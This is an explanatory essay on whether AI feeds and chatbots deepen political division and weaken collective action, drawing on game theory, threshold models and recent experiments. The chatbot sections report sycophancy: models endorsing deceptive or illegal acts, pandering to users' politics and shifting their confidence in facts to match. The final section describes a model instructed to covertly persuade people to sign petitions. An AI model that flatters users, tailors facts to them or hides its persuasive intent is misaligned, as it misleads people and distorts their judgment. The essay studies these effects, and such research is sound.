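# How AI could deepen social division, weaken collective action and contribute to catastrophe

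## Collective action, social division and catastrophic risk explained

One way artificial intelligence (AI) could indirectly contribute to a catastrophe is by deepening social division and making groups fail to act together. This could happen without a system escaping human control or a person using one as a weapon, which are the concerns of better-known accounts of AI risk. According to this argument, AI changes what people believe, through the news they see and the chatbots they talk to. It also changes who holds power, because employers and governments come to need fewer people. Groups then lose some of their ability to act together, and they fail to manage disruptions that a cooperating society would have contained, such as an epidemic or a financial panic. The harm grows until it is severe and perhaps irreversible.

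Each link can fail separately. People may see a great deal of AI-made propaganda and believe little of it, or believe it and still organize well. A government may handle an epidemic competently while its citizens detest one another. A society may suffer terribly and recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one step on a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole route. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but suppose each of the four links had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held. The whole chain would then hold about 41 percent of the time. At 50 percent per link, the figure would drop to about 6 percent.

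The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe leave out balancing feedback, the opposition and reform that harm tends to provoke. He argues that they contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and so depict a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful resistance. Resistance depends on people acting together, and economists and sociologists were studying when people manage to do that long before anyone worried about AI.

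### The free-rider problem

A collective action problem is a situation in which a group would gain if its members acted together, but each member has reason not to contribute or fears acting alone. The economist Mancur Olson made the first of these obstacles famous in the 1960s. Scholars had often assumed that people with a common interest would promote it, so that workers who stood to gain from a union would form one. The encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on a competing import. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby still gets the higher price, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money. Economists call someone who takes a shared benefit without contributing a free rider.

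Economists illustrate this with a public goods game. Four players have 10 units each, and each chooses whether to put them into a common pot. An organizer multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player receives 16. If one player holds back, the pot grows from 30 to 48 and each share is 12, but the free rider also keeps the original 10 and finishes with 22. Each unit contributed returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it up, so a player gains 6 by holding back 10, whatever the others do. If all four hold back for this reason, each finishes with 10 instead of 16.

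The problem is worse in larger groups. With the same multiplier and 1,000 players, each unit put in the pot returns 0.0016 units to its giver. Olson argued that small groups can escape the problem, partly because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and partly because members notice one another's behavior and can bargain. Large groups need what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. In the four-player game, a fine of more than 6 units on each free rider would make contributing the better choice. Unions have used picket lines and rules that make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer journals and insurance.

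Olson concluded that collective action tends to favor people who are already doing well, because established and well-placed groups have better access to selective incentives. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace to picket. This is one reason to ask how automation would affect leverage, the ability of a group to win concessions because others need its work, taxes, votes or obedience.

Olson's prediction covers only people who are rational and self-interested. Someone who likes doing their share, or dreads the neighbors' contempt, has different incentives. Olson did count social pressure among the selective incentives, though mainly in small groups or in large ones made up of many small groups.

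### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

The free-rider problem is the many-person form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a player who is certain that the others will contribute gains exactly as much by holding back as one who expects them not to.

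The four-player game poses a different problem if the organizer pays out only when all four players contribute and otherwise keeps the pot.

| What the other three do | Original game: contribute | Original game: hold back | All-or-nothing game: contribute | All-or-nothing game: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 16 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| None contributes | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Now a player who expects the others to contribute wants to contribute too, and a player who doubts them wants to hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Contributing is the better choice when the chance that all three others will contribute exceeds 10/16, or 62.5 percent. If a player treats the others' choices as independent, that requires a little over 85 percent confidence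 in each, so fairly mild distrust is enough to stop a project that all four players want.

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) distinguishes free-rider problems from assurance problems by their remedies. Solving a free-rider problem requires changing people's motives, for example through penalties or through repeated dealings in which anyone who cheats loses future cooperation. An assurance problem requires no such change, because each person already wants to join if the others do. Chwe notes that some scholars regard political protest as closer to an assurance problem, since a large crowd makes arrest less likely and success more likely. He adds that penalizing free riders also raises an assurance problem, because people usually want to help punish someone only if others will.

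The difference matters to the argument about AI because false beliefs about others can determine whether people cooperate in an assurance game. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, such beliefs do little extra damage, since everyone already has reason to hold back. Credible information about what others intend can likewise restore cooperation in an assurance game, but it does not solve a pure free-rider problem.

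### The threshold model

People differ in how many others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the share of the group they must see join before they join too. His main example was a riot, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting, migration and walking out of a dull lecture.

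In an example from Granovetter, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one participant because nobody is willing to be second. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

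In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Sudden jumps do not require the evenly spaced thresholds in the example. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions, keeping the average threshold at 25 and varying only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread. As the standard deviation rose toward about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increased to about six. Just past that point, it jumped to nearly 100.

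Chance also matters. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form from them at random. Granovetter calculated that 37 percent of such crowds would have no instigator, and another 14 percent would have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half of the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter.

Some of this fragility may come from the model's assumption that nobody acts before reaching their threshold. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to individual behavior, collective outcomes became less sensitive to the exact make-up of the group and so more predictable. An occasional person who joins early can fill a gap in thresholds that would otherwise stop everyone above it. Even so, the model suggests that the common approach of measuring how far AI shifts the average opinion could miss a large effect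 on collective action, or indicate one where there is none, because the outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds and on who can see whom.

### Common knowledge and hidden dissent

Before anyone has acted, people have no actions to observe and must judge what others are likely to do. To do so, each person needs to have heard the call to action, to know that the others heard it, and to know that the others know this about everyone else. Chwe uses the term common knowledge for the state in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two people achieve it when they make eye contact as someone shouts to them both.

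His Egyptian example shows what its absence can do. The price of a loaf of bread in Egypt stayed constant for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. After that, the government instead made the loaves gradually smaller and replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice that their own loaf had shrunk or tasted odd, but unlike with a publicly known price rise, nobody could be sure how many others had noticed.

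Chwe makes the same distinction for political messages. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers for Bob Dole's campaign phoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls as similar to the campaign's television commercials. But people watching a commercial know that many others are watching it too, while a voter who gets a call has little idea who else got one. A message that an AI system tailors to one reader is like the phone call in this respect, even if many people receive such messages. Chwe also observes that censors are harshest on public communication, such as mass meetings, flags and graffiti, which lets people learn that others have got the message too.

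People also conceal what they want. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In his model, people choosing what to say in public weigh the reputational rewards of supporting a side, which grow as that side gains supporters, against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore their own influence on who governs because one person has so little. While the opposition looks weak, many who hate the government praise it. Then a minor event makes the opposition look a little larger, and a few people decide to say what they think. This enlarges the opposition further, and public support for the government can collapse within weeks.

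Iran is Kuran's main case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran's *Now out of Never* later gave a similar account of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. The evidence is historical and partly retrospective, since private opinions under a dictatorship leave few traces until people feel safe enough to voice them. The theory is more useful for explaining why observers miss revolutions than for predicting when they will happen.

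Surveys have found that people misjudge each other's views even where nobody faces prison for speaking. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favored racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area favored it. A minority view can pass for the majority view for years if people in the majority don't learn how many others agree with them.

### Kinds of social division

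Writers on AI and politics often use "polarization" for several different things. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side. Issue polarization is distance between groups' positions on policy. Either can occur without the other. Two neighbors who want the same tax rate, for example, may still loathe each other over their party loyalties. Social fragmentation is broader than either kind of polarization. It occurs when a society splits into groups that share few facts, trust each other little and rarely cooperate.

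None of these necessarily prevents collective action. In Granovetter's example, suppose each threshold is a number of people and the crowd of 100 is split into two camps of 50 that notice only their own members. If one camp has the even thresholds and the other has the odd ones, only the instigator acts. The next person in the instigator's camp needs to see two others act first, and nobody in the odd camp starts. Without the split, all 100 would have acted. If one camp instead has the thresholds from 0 to 49 and the other has those from 50 to 99, everyone in the first camp acts and nobody in the second does. The crowd is equally divided in both cases, but the number who act depends on how the thresholds are distributed between the camps.

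Tight-knit camps may even have an advantage in acting collectively. Chwe discusses research on networks in which a person's friends tend to be friends with one another. News travels more slowly through these networks than through looser ones, but studies often find them better at coordinated action. His explanation is that people whose friends know each other have a better idea of what their friends know. Conflict can also give people a reason to organize. Jedlička expects that, under some conditions, rival interpretations of AI itself will create coalitions and policy demands, which will then lead to collective action.

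Division more directly threatens action that requires cooperation between several camps, such as accepting an election result or keeping to public-health rules. Effective organization within each camp does not guarantee safety, since a civil war takes a great deal of collective action on both sides. A finding that AI has made people angrier at their opponents would therefore not show whether it had made them less able to act or only changed whom they were willing to act with.

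### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and risk factors

A catastrophe, in the ordinary sense, is a disaster that kills or ruins the lives of a very large number of people. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, following the definition of existential risk in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Examples include extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilization from which people could never recover, and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age, however terrible, would not count if humanity eventually recovered. The Second World War was not an existential catastrophe, although it killed about 75 million people, some 3 percent of everyone then alive.

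Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar set of endpoints, but describe the last as permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilization and any realistic way to regain it. They accept that this could happen even if people were materially comfortable. The boundaries are open to dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys alternative definitions, which differ on whether to judge an event by what actually follows or by the prospects at the time, and on whether the loss that counts is of potential or of expected value. For claims about AI and division, the practical question is usually whether recovery remains possible, and a severe crisis does not by itself rule that out.

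An existential risk factor is a condition that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to prevent. The standard example is war between great powers, meaning the world's most powerful countries or blocs. Ord recounts how close the Cuban Missile Crisis came to nuclear use in 1962, when a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and an officer who happened to be aboard refused the consent that the launch required. But he also says in *The Precipice Revisited* that with present arsenals there is no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilization. Much of the concern is about a great-power war's other effects. It would wreck cooperation against other dangers, hurry governments into building new weapons, and leave survivors less able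 to withstand the next disaster. Tension without war could do some of the same damage.

The size of a risk factor is the amount by which total risk would fall if the factor were removed. If humanity faced a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe over a century, and a 9 percent chance if great-power war were ruled out, such wars would account for one percentage point of the risk, even if they never killed everyone directly.

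Some researchers consider the social effects of AI a potential existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, described how existing AI could contribute to established sources of existential risk by affecting power relationships and the information people receive. For example, AI in social media could damage political decision-making and so worsen pandemics and climate change. Such effects deserve attention because, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), many catastrophic risks have no purely technical remedy, and managing them depends partly on solving coordination problems and easing political tensions, which takes time. A stronger claim, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms can build up until a trigger causes a general breakdown.

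These are causal arguments, and nobody has measured how much risk the paths add. Covid-19 is the closest thing to a test so far. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, and he reports that it did so to some extent at first. The response later polarized along existing national and political lines, and he concluded that a common threat brings only a few months of unity. Yet researchers developed several different vaccines within about a year, when developing one had typically taken many years. Disunity can even help, because countries that refuse to copy one another's policies are less likely to all make the same mistake.

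## How feed algorithms and chatbots affect political division

Most claims that AI divides people politically concern feed algorithms, the programs that choose and order the posts each person sees on a social network. Similar claims about chatbots are newer. Either kind of system might change people's positions on policy, their feelings about the other side, or both. Several experiments seem to contradict one another, but they measured different things.

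### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023 and released a new version in January 2026, so outsiders can describe its main feed, called For You, in some detail. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and machine learning finds others elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, click on it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. *X algorithm*, the company's guide to the code, writes this as:

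Weighted score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The algorithm uses the user's reactions to make later predictions, so someone who often replies to posts about immigration will probably see more of them.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the company sets the weights by judging how much each reaction is worth. Under Twitter's 2023 rules, a like counted half as much as a repost, and a reply counted far more than either, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research center at New York University.

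Suppose a feed algorithm scores a post by multiplying a user's chance of liking it by 0.5 and their chance of replying by 13.5, then adding the results. A calm post about a housing bill has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.0675, or about 0.12. An insult aimed at the bill's opponents has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.405, or about 0.43. The insult ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it, because a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. X did use a reply weight of 13.5, but cut it to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. In this example, the cut would reduce the insult's score from 3.6 times the calm post's to 2.3 times. The calm post would rank first only if the reply weight fell below 1.2.

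The evidence that hostile posts get more reactions is less settled than the example assumes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which sensational, moralizing or hostile posts drew more engagement, including a field experiment on toxic posts. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts in general got more than non-political ones. A feed could therefore show people more hostility just by showing them more political posts.

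X's algorithmic For You feed seems to amplify divisive posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared it with the Following feed, which is limited to accounts the user follows. Political posts made up 38 percent of the Following feed and about 43 percent of For You, a relative increase of 14.2 percent. For You also had more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. Left-leaning users were shown more right-leaning posts too, which doesn't fit the popular theory that feeds divide people by giving each side more of what it already agrees with.

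### Turning the algorithm on and off

Feeds can also affect people by changing whom they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found evidence of this in an experiment on US users of X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

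| Percent of participants who: | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

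Turning the algorithm on shifted views to the right. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile if the answers follow a bell curve. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Affective polarization did not change significantly in either case.

According to the researchers, the result was lopsided because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. The algorithmic feed had a somewhat larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 percent against 14.6 percent) and a much smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3 percent against 26.7 percent). People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative political activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological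 feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to a chronological feed therefore leaves some of the algorithm's influence in place.

The table fits this account. People who switched to the algorithm ended up with views of Trump and Zelensky close to those of people who had used it all along. That could be a coincidence, though, because the two groups differed in other ways. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, and were older and more likely to have been to college. Reweighting the data to match such traits did not change the result, but the groups could still differ in something nobody measured, such as how much control people like to have over what they read. The finding about turning the algorithm on is also based on only about 1,200 people.

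The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but if it is real, the algorithm could have widened the gap between the parties' positions without making their supporters dislike each other more.

It is hard to know how well these results describe X today. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership isn't the only cause of the tilt. But Musk has since announced plans to update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and replace it with a lightweight version of Grok, his company's AI model, according to statements collected in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

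### Why other experiments found something different

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users saw a substantially different mix of political posts and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads also detected no such effect.

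Meta's algorithm may have had a political effect even though the Meta experiment found none. The experiment only turned the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did this on X. If the algorithm had already changed whom people followed, turning it off would not have undone that. The Meta experiment does suggest that switching established users to a chronological feed is a poor remedy.

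Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarization. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. An AI model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight, and such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added them to others' for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

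People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), while people who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension changing anything, so probably few were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

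These estimates are rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Feelings also changed by about as much in both experiments, which is hard to explain because the extension cut hostile posts by 91 percent in one and raised them by only 23 percent in the other. The experiments show that hostile posts can affect feelings, but not how much hostility X's own algorithm adds.

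That helps explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization. Switching to the algorithmic feed changed many things at once. It showed people more posts from political activists, but it also raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42 to 52 percent. A chronological feed also contains many hostile posts if the user follows people who write them. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed unchanged.

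The effects of reordering feeds remain small over longer periods. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the algorithms ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or careful reasoning, and one added news from a politically varied set of reliable outlets. Together, the algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly toward their own side. The two most effective algorithms lowered the index by about 0.04 standard deviations each. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend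 on a platform.

### Agreeable chatbots

The main concern with chatbots is sycophancy, which researchers define broadly as agreeing with users even when the agreement isn't warranted. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* that this rewards agreement, because people tend to like answers that match their expectations.

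Sycophancy is widespread among chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. These were personal disputes, and a chatbot that sides with a user in a quarrel won't necessarily agree with that user about tax policy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean everything from accepting false claims to failing to question how a user describes a situation.

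*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' political views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots' flattery made the conversations more enjoyable, while their one-sided choice of facts made participants' views more extreme.

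One-sided facts can mislead even if they are all true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rent-control law would work. Three studies each double the odds that it would, and three equally good studies each halve them. A person who hears about all six should still think 60 percent. If a chatbot mentions only the three favorable studies, the person's odds rise from 1.5:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92 percent. This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked the studies at random.

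Chatbots may also present the same issue differently to different people. Republicans in Congress often call the federal estate tax the "death tax," so using that term in a question can reveal the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) swapped such loaded terms without changing the substance of the questions. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of paired questions for models whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed commercial models. Models also moved their answers toward the user's side when told the user's ideology.

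Longer conversations may increase the effect. *AI Pandering* had AI models play users with various political outlooks and talk to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and expressed more or less confidence in the same facts depending on who the user seemed to be. No real users took part, so the study did not test whether people would believe what the chatbots said.

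Results for ordinary chatbots and real people are less alarming. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six popular models for about ten minutes on average. Most discussed policies such as tax reform, voting rules or the regulation of chatbots, while a control group talked about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The gap between Democrats and Republicans rose by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10, well within chance. The overall spread of opinion rose by about 0.1, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

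The researchers also compared the conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. But the polls had also narrowed the gap between the parties, by 0.31 points, and the chatbots did not.

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2026. He tested how the most widely used chatbots responded to people with a wide range of political views, and found that all of them nudged users away from the extremes and toward positions closer to those of experts, though Grok nudged them toward the center-right. His test and the one in *AI Pandering* both measured what chatbots say, but they had opposite results. The results may depend heavily on how users reveal their politics and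 how long they talk. The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is better evidence about division because it measured people's opinions, but it can't rule out a gradual effect from hundreds of conversations with the same agreeable assistant.

### More partisan but more polite

Wang and colleagues looked for effects outside the laboratory, in r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They compared comments from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and used the same months a year earlier to account for seasonal changes. Their sample had almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They measured ideology by how often each comment used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants."

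After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The shift was only 0.003 on a scale from -1 to 1, but most comments score close to the middle. The researchers calculate that the shift was enough to move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic, although researchers have often expected issue polarization and open hostility to rise together.

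Their explanation is that people used ChatGPT to write replies, which tended to agree with the comments they answered. When liberal users wrote with AI assistance, their replies to conservatives were more moderate than their normal comments, but their replies to other liberals were more liberal. The second effect was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more divided. Comments that seemed human-written also became more polite, perhaps because users adapted to a calmer forum.

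The study's weak point is that nobody knows which comments involved AI. The researchers relied partly on a detector that estimates the chance that a person wrote a given text, and treated the 30 percent of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. The detector's average estimate was only 28.6 percent, although about three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed, so it evidently misjudged a great many comments. The explanation for the overall change in the forum depends on this classification, though the change itself does not. The end of the 2022 midterm campaign might also have calmed people, since there was no such election the year before. However, the researchers found that the midterms did not explain the ideological shift among less active users.

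Even if the explanation is right, the study is only about what people posted. People may post a more partisan comment written by ChatGPT without becoming more partisan themselves, or post a polite one while still despising the other side.

### Chatbots that defy expectations

If agreement from their own side entrenches people, agreement from the other side might make them less entrenched. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose a political issue, wrote down an opinion and discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democratic or Republican supporter. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot supported the participant's own party and whether it agreed with the participant's opinion.

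The baseline group talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, since that is the most common kind of political conversation. Compared with this group, people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from the other party had 5.3 points less affective polarization, measured as the gap between their warmth toward the two parties. They also thought the parties were 9.6 points closer on the issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party also reduced affective polarization, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt less warmth toward their own party. Participants' own opinions didn't change in any group.

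That last result matters for cooperation because people often misjudge what others think, as in the survey Chwe cites on white Americans' support for segregation. Here a short conversation changed people's picture of the other party without persuading them of anything. But the experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the difference could come from the baseline chatbot making people more partisan.

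Most of the effects were gone when the researchers surveyed people again at least a month later, except that people whose own side had disagreed with them still thought they had less in common with it. Participants enjoyed these conversations less than the ones with an ally who agreed with them, and were less willing to have more of them. Companies that want people to keep using their chatbots therefore have little reason to offer such conversations.

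### Could chatbots make everyone think alike?

Some researchers worry instead that people's opinions could become too similar if hundreds of millions of them ask the same few models for advice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites studies in which AI assistance made people's writing and ideas more alike, and models how a shared writing assistant can reduce the variety of language in a population. Personalization can preserve that variety under some conditions.

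A simple averaging model shows how the two worries are related. Suppose a person holds opinion x, a chatbot expresses position s, and their conversation moves the person a fraction a of the way from x to s, so that the new opinion is (1 − a)x + as. Let two people start at 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and let a be 0.2. If the chatbot expresses a position of 5 to both, they end up at 3.4 and 6.6, and the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2. If it flatters them by expressing more extreme versions of their own views, at 2 and 8, they end up at 2.8 and 7.2, and the gap grows to 4.4. If it repeats each person's view, neither opinion changes. In this model, whether chatbots unite or divide people depends on how much their answers vary with the user.

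The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues supports one part of the worry about sameness. There was no significant overall difference in how six models from competing companies changed people's opinions. But the spread of opinion did not shrink, and if anything grew slightly. If similar chatbots shift everyone's opinions in the same direction by the same amount, people remain just as far apart.

Both problems could also occur at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that AI systems might separate users by identity while drawing content toward a narrow set of accepted ideas. Supporters of two parties could, for example, hear the same expert consensus on monetary policy but conflicting accounts of who won an election. Greater agreement would not necessarily make collective action easier, because people who reach the same view in private chatbot conversations may lack common knowledge that they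 agree. And if the models share a mistake, fewer people will be able to notice it.

### How much of the division comes from AI?

According to figures that Stray and colleagues use, affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or roughly 24 degrees in total. Twitter did not introduce its feed algorithm until 2016, so feeds can't have started the rise, although they may have contributed to it later. The 1.5-degree reduction that Stray and colleagues achieved by redesigning three feeds for six months equals about two and a half years of that rise.

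But experiments like theirs could understate the influence of feeds, because they change what a few thousand people see while everyone else's feed stays the same. If a platform changed its algorithm for all users, politicians and journalists might write differently to suit it, and people would hear different things from their friends. The browser extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarized. This is some evidence for a larger effect, though they gave up much more than Facebook's algorithm.

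It is also unclear how much harm a change of a few degrees in warmth toward the other side can do or prevent. The alternative feeds raised people's general trust in others by 1.7 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy for the other side. Political scientists disagree about whether affective polarization weakens support for democracy. The studies of feeds and chatbots have mostly involved Americans, and they measured opinions, feelings and online behavior. They give good reason to think that AI systems can shift all of these a little, but almost no direct evidence that the shifts have made groups worse at acting together.

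## AI persuasion and political mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilization, which gets people to act on what they already think. Collective action depends more directly on mobilization. In Granovetter's threshold model, a bystander who approves of a protest may still not join until 50 others have, and a better argument for the cause might not change that. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can get people to act.

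### Getting people to sign petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model. The researchers instructed the model to get the participant to sign a real petition, on a subject such as voting reform or facial recognition, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

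The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the second experiment, they also raised the share who directed a small charity payment to the organization by 6.1 points, and average support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

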